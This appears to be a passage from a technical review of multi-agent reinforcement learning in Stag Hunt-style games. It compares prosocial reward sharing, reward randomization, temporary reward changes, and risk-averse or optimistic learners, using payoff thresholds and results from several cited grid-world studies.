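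Xu and colleagues found a similar drop with their logarithmic fairness objective, here applied to the agents' long-run rewards. In Clean Up with seven agents and equal weights, agents trained on the plain sum collected about 40 apples per episode, nearly all picked by two agents. Agents trained on the fair objective collected about 120, spread fairly evenly. The logarithm divides each agent's contribution to the learning signal by that agent's expected long-run reward, and they argue that this reduces interference from other agents' rewards. Even with the fair objective, the group did best when each agent weighted the others' rewards 0.7 times as much as its own, and worst when each agent weighted all rewards equally.

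Training in these experiments lasted only 300,000 steps, so the gap may reflect how fast the agents learned rather than where they would have ended up. That would still support Peysakhovich and Lerer's warning, which was about speed, but it would be weaker evidence that a fair objective leads to a better equilibrium.

One remedy is to let agents learn the necessary skills before they share rewards. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) first train agents on their own rewards, adding players one at a time. They then gradually increase the share of reward that agents exchange. For Clean Up, they start from a policy trained with a single agent in an easier version of the game, because agents otherwise seldom discover that cleaning is worthwhile. They train agents this way partly to measure how much sharing a game requires, which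 is hard to do if agents fail for lack of skill.

### Small shares, shared totals and equal shares

Most of these later games are social dilemmas, so they provide little evidence about equilibrium selection. Coop Mining, another of Guo and colleagues' games, is the closest to a Stag Hunt. An agent can mine iron alone for 1 point, while mining gold requires several agents to work together and earns each of them more points.

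With individual rewards, the group earned 446. The total rose to 727 when each agent gave a co-player's reward a quarter of the weight of its own (α = 0.2 in a pair). Further sharing made almost no difference, with full sharing giving 726. Every other game needed more sharing.

Under the best-performing sharing ratio, agents earned more than selfish agents but mined less gold, so the improvement may have come partly from something other than coordination on gold. Guo and colleagues also found that when most of the group mines gold, an agent can do better by taking the iron that the others neglect, which gives the game some of the temptation of a social dilemma. Both findings make it harder to conclude that a small amount of prosociality is enough to move agents from iron to gold.

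Even when agents fully share rewards, their learning algorithm may be unable to represent the coordination problem. Morri and colleagues trained QMIX, which maximises the sum of the agents' rewards, on their repeated Stag Hunt, and it failed to reach the best outcome. QMIX combines a separate value estimate for each agent into a value for the pair, which can never fall when one of those estimates rises. In this game the pair earns 8 by hunting together, 2 if only one hunts and 4 by foraging together, so an agent that hunts raises the total if its partner hunts and lowers it if its partner forages. QMIX probably failed because no fixed ranking of an agent's two actions can express this.

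A reward for equality can also fail to increase the group's earnings. Guo and colleagues trained agents that receive a penalty when the ratio of the others' average reward to their own departs from a target. In Coop Mining, the group earned 416 when the target was equal rewards, slightly less than ordinary selfish agents earned, and 648 when the target favoured the others as much as possible.

The payoff table of a Stag Hunt shows why equality doesn't help much. Both players get the same when they hunt together and also when they forage together, so neither equilibrium incurs a penalty. Only the mismatched outcomes do, and if all payoffs are positive, the penalty d is the same for the lone hunter and the forager. The threshold becomes

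p* = (m − g + d) / (h − c + m − g + 2d).

In the running example, with a constant added to make every payoff positive, this threshold is (3 + d)/(4 + 2d). It falls from 3/4 toward 1/2 as the penalty grows, without reaching 1/2, so two agents that start from an even split would still end up foraging, however strongly they dislike inequality. Two fully prosocial agents would end up hunting from the same start, because their threshold is 3/8.

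## Grid-world experiments that change the reward and then restore it

In the experiments described so far, agents trained on the same reward throughout. In a Stag Hunt, a designer may need to change the reward only temporarily. Once the agents hunt together, the designer can restore the original payoffs and see whether they keep doing so. Two research groups tried this on grids where ordinary training ended in the safe outcome. Most of the temporary rewards that worked did not involve concern for the partner.

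### Why agents might keep hunting under the original reward

Joint hunting is a strict equilibrium, so an agent that stops hunting while its partner continues does worse. As long as the partner hunts more often than the threshold requires, learning pushes a selfish agent back toward hunting after a mistake. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a cooperator starts to drift away from cooperation as soon as the designer withdraws the extra reward.

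Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, compared the two cases directly. They added a planner that learns to steer two selfish policy-gradient learners toward cooperation by rewarding and punishing them. Each learner initially cooperated a quarter of the time. The planner was active for 4,000 rounds and inactive for the next 4,000. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation at the end of each stage, averaged over ten runs.

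| | Never a planner | With the planner | After the planner stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt (h = 3, c = 2, m = 1, g = 0)** | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |

In a second experiment, the planner could only move reward from one learner to the other. Mutual hunting then averaged 69%, with a spread consistent with seven successful runs and three failures. Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution is a weak tool in a Stag Hunt because it can't make joint hunting more attractive or joint foraging less so. Prosocial rewards have the same limitation. But in this game α* is 1/2, so splitting all rewards equally would have made hunting weakly dominant. The three failures were therefore probably due to what the planner learned to do rather than to a limit of redistribution itself.

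Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* that policy-gradient learners in Markov games can converge to a strict equilibrium if they start close enough to it. Small enough learning steps make the probability of convergence arbitrarily close to 1, even when the learners estimate their gradients from noisy episodes. The probability stays below 1 because a run of unlucky estimates can always move the learners away from the equilibrium.

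The theorem covers policies that store a separate set of probabilities for every state, not neural networks. It also requires every change of policy to lower the agent's reward, which is rarely true on a grid. An agent that has to go two squares right and two squares down can often start in either direction and arrive at the same time. Because switching between these routes doesn't lower its reward, the equilibrium isn't strict in the sense of the proof.

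Researchers who study "steering", in which a mediator pays learning agents to move them toward a chosen outcome, use the Stag Hunt for similar reasons. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) opens with the problem of moving a pair of agents from foraging to hunting while keeping payments low. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) notes that steering is fairly easy in its Stag Hunt because the target is already a strict equilibrium of the original game.

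### Training on many different rewards

The pair still has to learn to hunt together. Tang and colleagues, who gave an upper bound on how often policy gradient achieves this in a one-shot game, studied the problem in two games adapted from Peysakhovich and Lerer. Monster-Hunt is Markov Stag Hunt with apples in place of the plants and a monster in place of the stag. The monster still chases the nearest agent, and a joint catch still gives each agent 5 points. An agent that meets the monster alone loses 2 points, and an apple is worth 2. An episode lasts 50 steps. Their version of Escalation keeps the lit path and the growing penalty, with a multiplier of 0.9.

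Selfish PPO agents in Monster-Hunt settled on eating apples. Agents trained on the shared reward did not find the best strategy either. Four other techniques also failed, including a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and keeping the best of several trained pairs.

Sharing probably fell short for the same reason as in Markov Stag Hunt, where untrained agents nearly always met the stag alone. With these payoffs, an early meeting with the monster is worth about −1.7 points on average to a selfish agent and −0.8 to a fully prosocial one, so both learn to avoid it. Without the penalty, the average would be slightly positive for both.

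Tang and colleagues therefore change the agents' rewards. Their method, reward randomization, represents a reward as a list of weights, one for each kind of event. In Monster-Hunt, the original weights are 5 for catching the monster together, 2 for eating an apple and −2 for meeting the monster alone. The method draws random sets of weights between −5 and 5 and trains a separate pair of agents on each set. Every pair then plays the original game, and the pair with the highest score continues training on the original reward. Before that last stage, the pair's value network (which predicts future reward) trains alone for a while, because its predictions still fit the altered game.

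For one-shot Stag Hunts, Tang and colleagues argue that if all four payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, each draw produces a hunting pair with a probability of at least 0.4, however harsh the original penalty. This bound is slightly too high because their proof counts some games in which both agents at first hunt more often but one later returns to foraging. Under exact gradient ascent, the probability is 3/8. The difference matters little in practice, since ten draws still produce at least one hunting pair 99% of the time. Ten restarts with the original payoffs would do so only about 4% of the time in the game with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = −20.

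Another experiment used a ten-round version with g = −50. Selfish agents always foraged and earned 20 points between them. The best altered reward paid 4 for a joint hunt and nothing for anything else. Agents trained on it earned 74.8 of a possible 80 points when they played for the original payoffs. Under the altered reward, an agent loses nothing by hunting alone, so its threshold is zero, compared with 0.47 for a fully prosocial agent in a single round with the original payoffs.

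In Monster-Hunt, the most successful altered rewards gave no points for apples and gave an agent points even for meeting the monster alone. With the weights (5, 0, 2), some pairs learned to pursue the monster together, while others walked to a corner and waited for it. Further training on the original reward led to the best strategy in every run, in which the two agents first find each other and then walk toward the monster side by side. The original reward therefore sustained the joint hunt and also turned pairs that waited into pairs that pursued. There were only three runs, although a version with three agents also succeeded.

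A smaller change was enough in the Escalation game. Tang and colleagues removed the penalty but kept the point for each joint step, and the agents learned the best strategy without further training on the original reward.

The method assumes that a designer knows which events matter and can change both agents' rewards. Choosing the best of several pairs also helps somewhat, but it can't be the main reason the method succeeds in Monster-Hunt, because choosing the best of equally many selfish pairs did worse.

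### Shared reward and sacrifice in Agar.io

The third game is a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players steer cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents chase five scripted cells, which flee. Because larger cells move more slowly, an agent seldom catches one alone, but two agents can surround it. An agent that stays close to its partner risks being eaten once the partner is 1.2 times as large. The temptation to eat a partner makes Agar.io partly a social dilemma, unlike the two grid games.

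An agent earns reward equal to the mass it gains. In the standard setting, but not the aggressive one, it also loses reward for any mass it loses. The table gives one agent's average reward per episode under the original rules and the number of times it caught a scripted cell with its partner close by.

| | Standard: reward | Standard: joint catches | Aggressive: reward | Aggressive: joint catches |
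|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| **Best of several selfish runs** | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.01 |
| **Fully prosocial (α = 0.5)** | 3.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0.03 |
| **Reward randomization, after the original reward returned** | 4.3 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 2.0 |

In the standard setting, the shared reward did best of the altered rewards. Agents with α = 0.25 earned 3.2, between the selfish and the fully prosocial agents. Tang and colleagues trained the fully prosocial pair for 40 million steps and then switched it to the selfish reward for another 17 million. Joint catches fell only from 2.2 to 2.0 per episode, and the reward rose from 3.8 to 4.3 because the agents also hunted more on their own. Of their experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether prosocial rewards can be temporary. However, the best of several selfish runs did about as well as the prosocial pair had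 before the switch, so in this setting prosociality mostly made a good result more reliable.

In the aggressive setting, fully prosocial pairs, which share their rewards, almost never hunted together. The smaller agent waited in a corner for the larger one to eat it, a behaviour that Tang and colleagues call Sacrifice. Agents in this setting are not penalized for losing mass, so the pair's combined reward rises by the mass transferred, even though their total mass does not increase. This gives an agent that counts its partner's reward a reason to let itself be eaten, which a selfish agent does not have.

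The best altered reward here involved no sharing and gave agents nothing for eating each other. Agents trained on it learned to hunt together, and after the return to the original reward they scored 8.9, two and a half times as much as selfish agents. But part of this score comes from the same loophole. Once they were large, the agents took turns splitting into pieces and letting the other eat some of the pieces.

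Tang and colleagues also used the many pairs they had trained, which had different habits, as partners for a new agent that had to work out from a partner's behaviour whether to cooperate. In Monster-Hunt, with an unfamiliar partner that sought out joint hunts, this agent made about 21 joint catches per episode and met the monster alone only 0.4 times. With a partner that only ate apples, it made about 3 joint catches and ate 14 apples. With partners that pursued the monster on their own, results varied so much between runs that the averages mean little. When this approach works, the agent does not keep losing reward on hunts that its partner will never join.

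### Rewarding unfamiliar behaviour

Reward randomization requires a list of relevant events. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, remove this requirement by making the reward depend on what the agents have already learned. The first policy trains on the game's reward and, in Monster-Hunt, learns to eat apples. A second policy then starts from scratch. After each episode, the method calculates how likely the first policy would have been to take the same actions. If they were unlikely enough, the new policy learns from the game's reward. Otherwise, a bonus for differing from the first policy replaces the game's reward for that episode. Each later policy has to differ from all earlier ones.

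The original reward returns without a fixed schedule. Early in training, most episodes are too similar to those of the old policies and earn only the bonus. As the new policy diverges from the old ones, more of its episodes pass the test, until it trains on the game's reward alone.

Over 20 such rounds in Monster-Hunt, Zhou and colleagues found pairs that ate apples, pairs that waited for the monster in a corner or at an edge, and pairs that pursued it. Twenty restarts of ordinary policy gradient produced only pairs that ate apples. In Escalation, the second policy already cooperated for the whole episode.

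A bonus for unusual actions was not enough for the agents to find the pursuit strategy, because there are many ways to wait for a monster and each one counts as new. Zhou and colleagues had to add a bonus for earning points in situations where a model trained on the earlier policies predicted the reward badly. Neither bonus gives an agent a stake in its partner's reward, and the agents hunt together because the method keeps them from settling on apples again.

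### Eight versions of the same hunt

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) kept the payoffs fixed and varied how the stag and the agents move. Their game uses a 5 × 5 grid with one stag and two plants. Agents that reach the stag together get 25 points each, an agent that reaches it alone loses 1, and a plant is worth 2. Once an agent receives any of these rewards, it freezes until its partner receives one too, and then the episode ends. Each agent therefore gets one outcome per episode, as in a one-shot game.

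The eight versions combine three choices: the agents start in the two upper corners or at random positions, the stag starts in the centre or at a random position, and the stag follows the nearest agent or wanders. Yasir and colleagues trained five pairs of selfish PPO agents on each version for 1,000 iterations of 4,000 steps. A pair that always hunts earns 50 points per episode, and a pair that always forages earns 4.

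In five versions, the average rose well above 4, so the agents hunted together at least some of the time. These included all four versions in which the stag follows the agents. In three of the four versions with a wandering stag, the pairs almost always foraged. To check whether the agents needed more time, Yasir and colleagues tuned the training settings for these three versions, added an exploration bonus and trained for 12,000 iterations (48 million steps), but the agents still foraged.

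They then changed the reward for 500 iterations. Plants were worth nothing and agents lost half a point at every step, so an agent lost as much by waiting two steps as by meeting the stag alone. They restored the original reward for the next 500 iterations. In all three versions, the agents went on hunting and earned several times as much as foragers.

However, the agents hunted together only some of the time. After the original reward was restored, agents in the three versions averaged about 15, 11 and 8 points per episode. A joint hunt pays 25 and every other outcome pays between −1 and 2, so the pairs must have hunted together in roughly 60%, 40% and 30% of episodes. The test also lasted only 2 million steps, half as long as the first round of training and a twenty-fourth as long as the extended runs, so it could have missed a slow return to foraging. The settings listed for it include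 no exploration bonus, so the agents had little pressure to abandon a habit they had already acquired.

### Risk and the difficulty of discovery

Yasir and colleagues explain the failures by analogy with the one-shot game. In their view, randomness in the environment makes agents uncertain and leads them to forage, which they call the risk-dominant equilibrium. To support this, they built payoff tables from trained policies, as Leibo and colleagues did for Wolfpack, averaging rewards over 5,000 episodes. The tables for all three versions are Stag Hunts.

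They don't calculate the threshold belief, but it can be calculated from their measurements. The next table gives it for the first agent in each pair, and the second agent's thresholds differ by less than 0.02. The last column shows the effect full prosociality would have.

| Start positions (wandering stag) | h | c | m | g | Selfish p* | Fully prosocial p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents and stag fixed** | 15.29 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
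| **Agents random, stag fixed** | 10.76 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **Agents and stag random** | 8.38 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

All the selfish thresholds are far below one half, so hunting is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The same is true of the payoffs that Yasir and colleagues set for the game (h = 25, c = m = 2 and g = −1), which give a threshold of 0.12. If selfish agents only had to choose between these finished policies, exact gradient ascent from random starting probabilities would lead to hunting in at least 93% of cases. Fear of an unreliable partner therefore can't explain why the trained agents foraged.

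The measured payoff for a lone hunter is also above −1, which means an agent trained to hunt often took a plant when its partner didn't come. As in the earlier example with an approach step, being able to turn back made hunting less risky.

The strongest evidence against an explanation based on risk comes from a check in which Yasir and colleagues trained a single controller to move both agents and maximise their combined reward. This controller had no partner to distrust, yet it ended up foraging in the same three versions. It also did badly in some runs of the easier versions, including the one with no randomness.

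Randomness alone doesn't explain the pattern either, because in one setup more randomness made hunting easier to learn. When the agents started in the corners and the stag wandered, they learned to hunt if the stag started in a random position but not if it started in the centre.

A better explanation is that the agents rarely discover the joint hunt. Risk, as measured by the threshold belief, concerns what a competent hunter loses if its partner doesn't come, while discovery depends on how often agents that can't yet hunt happen to succeed together. With the intended payoffs, an agent gains on average by going to the stag if its partner is there at least 12% of the time, or 6% if the agent is fully prosocial. Two agents that wander at random share a square only about 4% of the time, less than either threshold. Plants give a reward at once, so an agent learns to walk straight to them, and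 its behavior becomes fixed before it happens to complete a joint hunt.

This estimate is too rough to explain why agents succeed when the stag follows them, since they share squares just as rarely at first. Two agents standing together can wait for a stag that follows them, but they must both reach a wandering stag on the same step. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's original game, agents learned to flee from a stag that followed them. The penalty for meeting the stag alone was larger in that game, relative to the reward for a joint hunt.

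Prosocial rewards are unlikely to solve this problem. The single controller gave both agents' rewards full weight and could coordinate their moves perfectly, yet it still failed. The comparison isn't exact, because Yasir and colleagues did not train separate prosocial agents, and a controller that has to choose among 25 combinations of moves may have difficulties of its own. Removing the easy reward did work when it was gone long enough for the agents to learn to reach the stag together.

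In Escalation, the main obstacle was risk, since removing the penalty was enough by itself. In Monster-Hunt, a penalty discouraged agents from approaching the monster, and they rarely made a joint catch by chance. The successful rewards addressed both problems. Training a single controller on the combined reward can give a designer some idea of which problem is present. If the controller learns to hunt while separate selfish agents forage, a prosocial reward is worth trying. If the controller also forages, the agents first need to experience successful joint hunts, for example through an easier version of the game or temporary removal of the safe reward.

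## Safe policies, risk aversion and optimism

Agents can also differ in how they treat uncertainty about a partner, even if each cares only about its own reward. A cautious agent gives extra weight to the chance of hunting the stag alone, and an optimistic one to the chance of a joint hunt. Either attitude can change which equilibrium a pair reaches.

### Entropic risk and the threshold

A risk-neutral agent values an uncertain payoff X at its average. The entropic risk measure replaces the average with

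(1/β) log E[e^(βX)],

where β is the agent's attitude to risk. When β is close to 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. A positive β gives good outcomes more weight, so the agent is risk-seeking. A negative β gives bad outcomes more weight, so the agent is risk-averse. For small β, the value is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance.

Suppose the partner in the running example hunts 75% of the time. Hunting then has an average payoff of 1, the same as foraging. An agent with β = −1 values hunting at −0.67, and an agent with β = 1 values it at 1.72. Both value foraging at 1, because its payoff is 1 whatever the partner does.

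An equivalent reading of the formula explains why researchers connect risk aversion with robustness. A risk-averse agent evaluates hunting as if an adversary could make the partner less reliable but incurred a penalty for departing from the partner's true behaviour. With β = −1, the adversary cuts the partner's chance of hunting from 75% to 5%. The average payoff falls to −1.79, the penalty adds back 1.12, and the total is −0.67.

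Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, derive the threshold belief for agents of this kind. In the letters used here, it is

p* = (e^(βm) − e^(βg)) / [(e^(βh) − e^(βc)) + (e^(βm) − e^(βg))].

This is the earlier formula with each payoff x replaced by e^(βx). The table applies it to the running example. The last two columns assume, as before, that both agents have the same threshold and that their starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

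| β | Threshold p* | Certain to hunt | Certain to forage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1 (risk-averse)** | 0.97 | 0.1% | 94% |
| **−0.5** | 0.90 | 1% | 81% |
| **0 (risk-neutral)** | 0.75 | 6% | 56% |
| **0.5** | 0.54 | 21% | 30% |
| **1 (risk-seeking)** | 0.36 | 41% | 13% |
| **2** | 0.14 | 75% | 2% |

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the threshold falls continuously from 1 to 0 as β rises if joint hunting pays more than joint foraging and a lone hunter does worse than the forager. Every generalized Stag Hunt meets both conditions. In the running example, β = 0.94 gives a threshold of 3/8, the same as full prosociality. The value 0.94 is meaningful only in this game, because β depends on the units of reward. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, β must be divided by ten to represent the same attitude, whereas α stays the same.

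*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses prospect theory, an alternative to entropic risk as a model of caution. In this theory, a person compares each outcome with a reference point, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Without the theory's distortion of probabilities, the threshold in the running example rises from 0.75 to 0.86 if the reference point is the forager's payoff of 1. If the agent has become used to earning 2 from joint hunts, foraging feels like a loss, and the threshold falls to 0.70. Loss aversion therefore makes an agent slower to start hunting, and also slower to stop once it is used to joint hunts.

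### Stag and hare on a 9 × 9 grid

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) tested risk aversion in their Dynamic Stag Hunt, which is played on a 9 × 9 grid over 75 steps. Hares lie next to the agents' starting squares, and stags lie in the four corners. An agent picks up a stag or a hare by walking over it and can swap it for the other kind. When two agents carrying something stand next to each other, either can trigger an exchange. If both hold stags, each gets 4, and if both hold hares, each gets 2. If they hold different things, the stag holder gets 0 and the hare holder gets 2. Both then restart with nothing, so a pair can complete several exchanges in an episode.

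As a one-shot game, this has a threshold of exactly one half, so neither outcome is risk-dominant, although Gonzales and colleagues describe the hare outcome that way. The game is well suited to showing the effect of risk attitudes because any risk aversion moves the threshold above one half.

Their algorithm computes both agents' policies together instead of using independent learners. After each batch of episodes, it works backward from the last step and fits a linear estimate of what every pair of actions is worth to each agent in each state. It adds a bonus for rarely seen combinations to encourage exploration. These estimates form a small payoff table for every state. The algorithm solves each table for an equilibrium in which both agents are risk-averse and choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. If the agents are risk-averse enough and their choices are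 random enough, this equilibrium is unique. Uniqueness matters because a method that looks for ordinary Nash equilibria may find several in each state, and a tiny error in the estimates can make it switch between them.

Gonzales and colleagues use the risk parameter τ in two opposite ways. In their formula, a larger τ means more risk aversion, but in their description of the experiments, the agents with the smallest τ are the risk-averse ones. The results support the second usage. Under the formula, agents with a very small τ should behave almost like the risk-neutral agents, which settled on stag, but the agents with the smallest τ settled on hare.

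On that reading, the strongly risk-averse pairs earned a total of about 20 per episode, and the least risk-averse pairs earned about 60. The risk-neutral agents also converged on stag, with returns between the two. If these totals are the sum of both agents' payoffs, 60 corresponds to seven or eight stag exchanges and 20 to only five hare exchanges. The strongly risk-averse pairs would then have completed fewer exchanges even though hares were closer, so their choice of equilibrium may not explain the whole gap. Each setting was trained only once, for 5,000 episodes, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

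Next, Gonzales and colleagues made the partners unreliable. At each step, with some probability, the partner took one fixed action, such as moving in a particular direction, instead of following its trained policy. They measured what share of its original return each pair kept, averaged over 200 test episodes. The hare pairs kept most of their return at every noise level, while the stag pairs lost a sharply growing share as noise increased.

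This measure makes the safe policy look better than a comparison of earnings would. In the one-shot version, if a partner fails to bring its stag 30% of the time, a stag holder's average falls from 4 to 2.8, a loss of 30%. A hare holder loses nothing but still earns only 2. On the grid, a stag pair that started at 60 could lose two-thirds of its return before it earned less than an undisturbed hare pair. The experiment shows that joint stag hunting is more fragile, but that alone does not make it the worse choice.

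### What a safe policy protects against

The case for foraging is strongest when a designer doesn't know who the partner will be. In the running example, foraging earns more on average if fewer than three-quarters of an agent's partners are hunters. A forager is also guaranteed at least m, whatever its partner does.

However, foraging protects only the forager. A partner that hunts alone gets −2 instead of 2, so each agent's caution makes hunting riskier for the other.

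On a grid, an agent may get most of the protection without giving up the hunt. In the earlier version with an approach step, an agent that sees no partner turns back and loses 0.2. With β = −1, the threshold for setting out is 0.26, compared with 0.97 for hunting without first seeing a partner, assuming that two agents who both arrive will hunt. A designer worried about unreliable partners may therefore gain more by letting agents see each other than by training them to be cautious.

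Risk aversion can also increase cooperation when contributing is the safe choice. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which agents share a reward but each agent's effort reduces only its own payoff. In one example, both agents receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces an agent's payoff by 0.4. An agent that works is therefore certain to get 0.6, while one that leaves the work to its partner gets 1 if the partner works and 0 otherwise. A risk-neutral agent leaves the work to its partner if it is at least 60% sure that the partner will do it. A risk-averse agent with β = −1 needs to be 71% sure. Risk aversion thus makes an agent more willing to contribute, but if both agents work, they earn 1.2 in total, compared with 1.6 if only one does.

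Qu and colleagues trained such agents by replacing each one's partner with an adversary, which tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for behaving differently from the real partner. They tested this in a kitchen game where both agents share the reward for putting onions in a pot and each is penalized for its own movement. Ordinary PPO pairs always ended with one agent doing the work while the other avoided moving. Two agents that had learned to stand still achieved little when they were later paired. The risk-averse agents all learned to work and got more reward in training, and their reward barely fell with unfamiliar partners.

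In Tag, where two chasers pursue a runner, the risk-averse agents did slightly worse with the partners and runner they had trained with, but better with new ones. Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of language models to debate maths problems. When they paired models of different sizes that had not trained together, the share of problems both answered correctly was 3% to 19% higher, in relative terms, for the risk-averse models.

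Gonzales and colleagues found a similar pattern in Overcooked, another kitchen game, where two cooks must make soup together. When the partner's action was replaced 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the risk-neutral and Nash agents kept less than 40%. These kitchen games have no equivalent of foraging, the safe option in a Stag Hunt, so an agent can only become more robust by getting better at the joint task. In a Stag Hunt, the same training can make an agent more robust by teaching it to forage instead of hunt.

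### Risk attitudes in large populations

Mohammadi and colleagues study the long-run behavior of a large population of agents who meet at random to play a coordination game. At each step, one agent reconsiders its action. It usually picks the best reply to the current population, judged by entropic risk, but occasionally makes a mistake. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time at a single equilibrium.

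If every mistake is equally likely, the population leaves foraging when a share p* starts hunting by mistake, and leaves hunting when a share 1 − p* starts foraging by mistake. The equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave lasts longer, so hunting is the long-run outcome when the threshold p* is below one half. In the running example, the long-run outcome changes from foraging to hunting when β rises above about 0.61. If agents make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it, β has to exceed about 0.90. A high enough β leads to hunting under both assumptions, but a designer would need to know how agents err to choose a suitable value.

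When two large populations of equal size have different attitudes to risk, the result of Mohammadi and colleagues reduces to the familiar condition that hunting lasts if their thresholds sum to less than 1. One sufficiently bold population can therefore sustain hunting in the long run even if the other is risk-neutral. In the running example, a risk-neutral population has a threshold of 3/4, so the other's must be below 1/4, which requires a β of about 1.4.

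Mohammadi and colleagues simulated two populations of 100 agents that preferred different equilibria. As one population became more risk-seeking, more runs ended at the equilibrium that gave it the higher payoff.

The theory extends to games with many actions. If one joint action gives a player a higher payoff than any other action ever could, sufficiently risk-seeking agents in a large population select it. Two-player weak-link games meet this condition, although the theorem on prosociality gives no guarantee for them. If each unit of the lower of the two efforts adds 2 to a player's payoff and each unit of the player's own effort subtracts 1, any β above log 2 (about 0.69) is enough to select the highest effort. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's because it describes where a population ends up after a very long time and doesn't show that the worse equilibria disappear.

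### Optimism and forgiveness

Researchers working on teams with a shared reward also arrived at risk seeking, but for a different reason. Independent learners judge an action by its average result. If the partner is still exploring, an action that needs precise cooperation looks bad even when it is part of the best joint policy. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that an optimistic correction for this problem can be written as entropic risk with a positive β. Each agent evaluates its policy as if the team could improve on its current behaviour, with a penalty that grows with the size of the improvement.

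They tested this with two agents that each move around a ring of four positions. The best outcome requires both to stand at position 2. If one is there and the other drifts to position 1 or 3, both lose 10. Position 4 gives a smaller reward, but errors there do less harm. Even with exact calculations in place of noisy samples, the risk-neutral agents spent most of their time at position 4, whereas the optimistic agents spent most of theirs at position 2.

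In a second test, two agents had to balance a ball on a table. The best optimistic version averaged 169.2 over ten runs, and ordinary Q-learning averaged 167.1. That difference is small enough to be chance, though the optimistic agents' results varied less between runs.

Lenient learning is an earlier form of the same idea. A lenient agent ignores some disappointing results because its partner may still be exploring. In the Q-learning version described in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each action in each situation has a temperature that starts high and falls whenever the agent tries that action. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) gives the leniency as 1 − e^(−KT), where T is the temperature and K is a constant. The higher the leniency, the more often the agent ignores a result that would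 lower its estimate of the action's value.

In the running example, an agent that ignores 90% of its lone hunts will come to rate hunting above foraging if its partner hunts more than 23% of the time. Without leniency, the threshold is 75%, and it returns to that level as leniency fades. If the partner has learned to hunt by then, the pair keeps hunting without any lasting change to how either agent learns.

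Optimism that never fades is more dangerous. If the partner only ever hunts 30% of the time, an agent that always ignores 90% of its lone hunts keeps hunting and averages −0.8 a round, when it could get 1 by foraging. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that constant risk seeking helped in a simple payoff table but failed in longer and more complex episodes.

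### Optimism compared with concern for a partner

An optimistic agent gives less weight to its own bad outcomes, while a prosocial agent also gives weight to its partner's outcomes. Both optimism and prosociality can lower the threshold in a Stag Hunt, but only prosociality can remove the joint foraging equilibrium. Optimism can't remove it because an agent that is certain its partner will forage also forages, whatever the value of β. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues prove that in Markov games with shared rewards, their optimistic objective has the same equilibria as the original game when only deterministic policies are considered.

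The difference matters when the partner is selfish and starts with a low belief that the other agent will hunt. In the earlier game with h = 5, c = 4, m = 2 and g = 0, a selfish agent needs a belief of 2/3 to hunt. The threshold is 0.06 for an optimistic agent with β = 1 and zero for a prosocial agent with α = 0.5. Suppose each agent's belief moves by 0.1 a round towards what the other agent did. If the optimist starts at 0.5 and a selfish partner at 0.3, the optimist hunts alone four times and then both hunt. If the partner starts at 0.1, the optimist gives up after five lone hunts, when the partner's belief is only 0.6, and both forage from then on. A prosocial agent with α slightly above 0.5 would hunt alone a sixth time, which would raise the partner's belief to 0.7, above its threshold.

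Giving up helps against a partner that will never cooperate. Optimism is also safer if the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so a one-shot agent defects at every β. A selfish partner therefore can't exploit the agent's optimism as it could exploit concern.

Optimism works well when a partner is only exploring, because the resulting failures are temporary and the agent is right to discount them. Prosociality helps less in that case, and not at all when the agents already share rewards.

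When a partner is permanently unreliable, moderate prosociality is the better guide to what benefits the pair. Suppose the partner in the running example hunts 20% of the time. An agent with β = 2 hunts, and so loses 2.2 points a round compared with foraging, while the pair loses 1.4. An agent with α = 0.5 forages, because hunting would lower the pair's total. This agent would still accept a loss of its own if the pair gained, so a designer who cares only about that agent's payoff should leave it selfish.

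In an ordinary Stag Hunt, enough risk aversion always makes foraging the long-run choice. But when both agents are fully prosocial, a mismatch is worth the same to each, and Mohammadi and colleagues' results then imply that the threshold is below one half at every β. Hunting is therefore the long-run choice even for very risk-averse agents. In the running example, an agent with β = −1 has a threshold of 0.97 if it is selfish and 0.46 if it is fully prosocial.

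## Whether the gain lasts as learning continues

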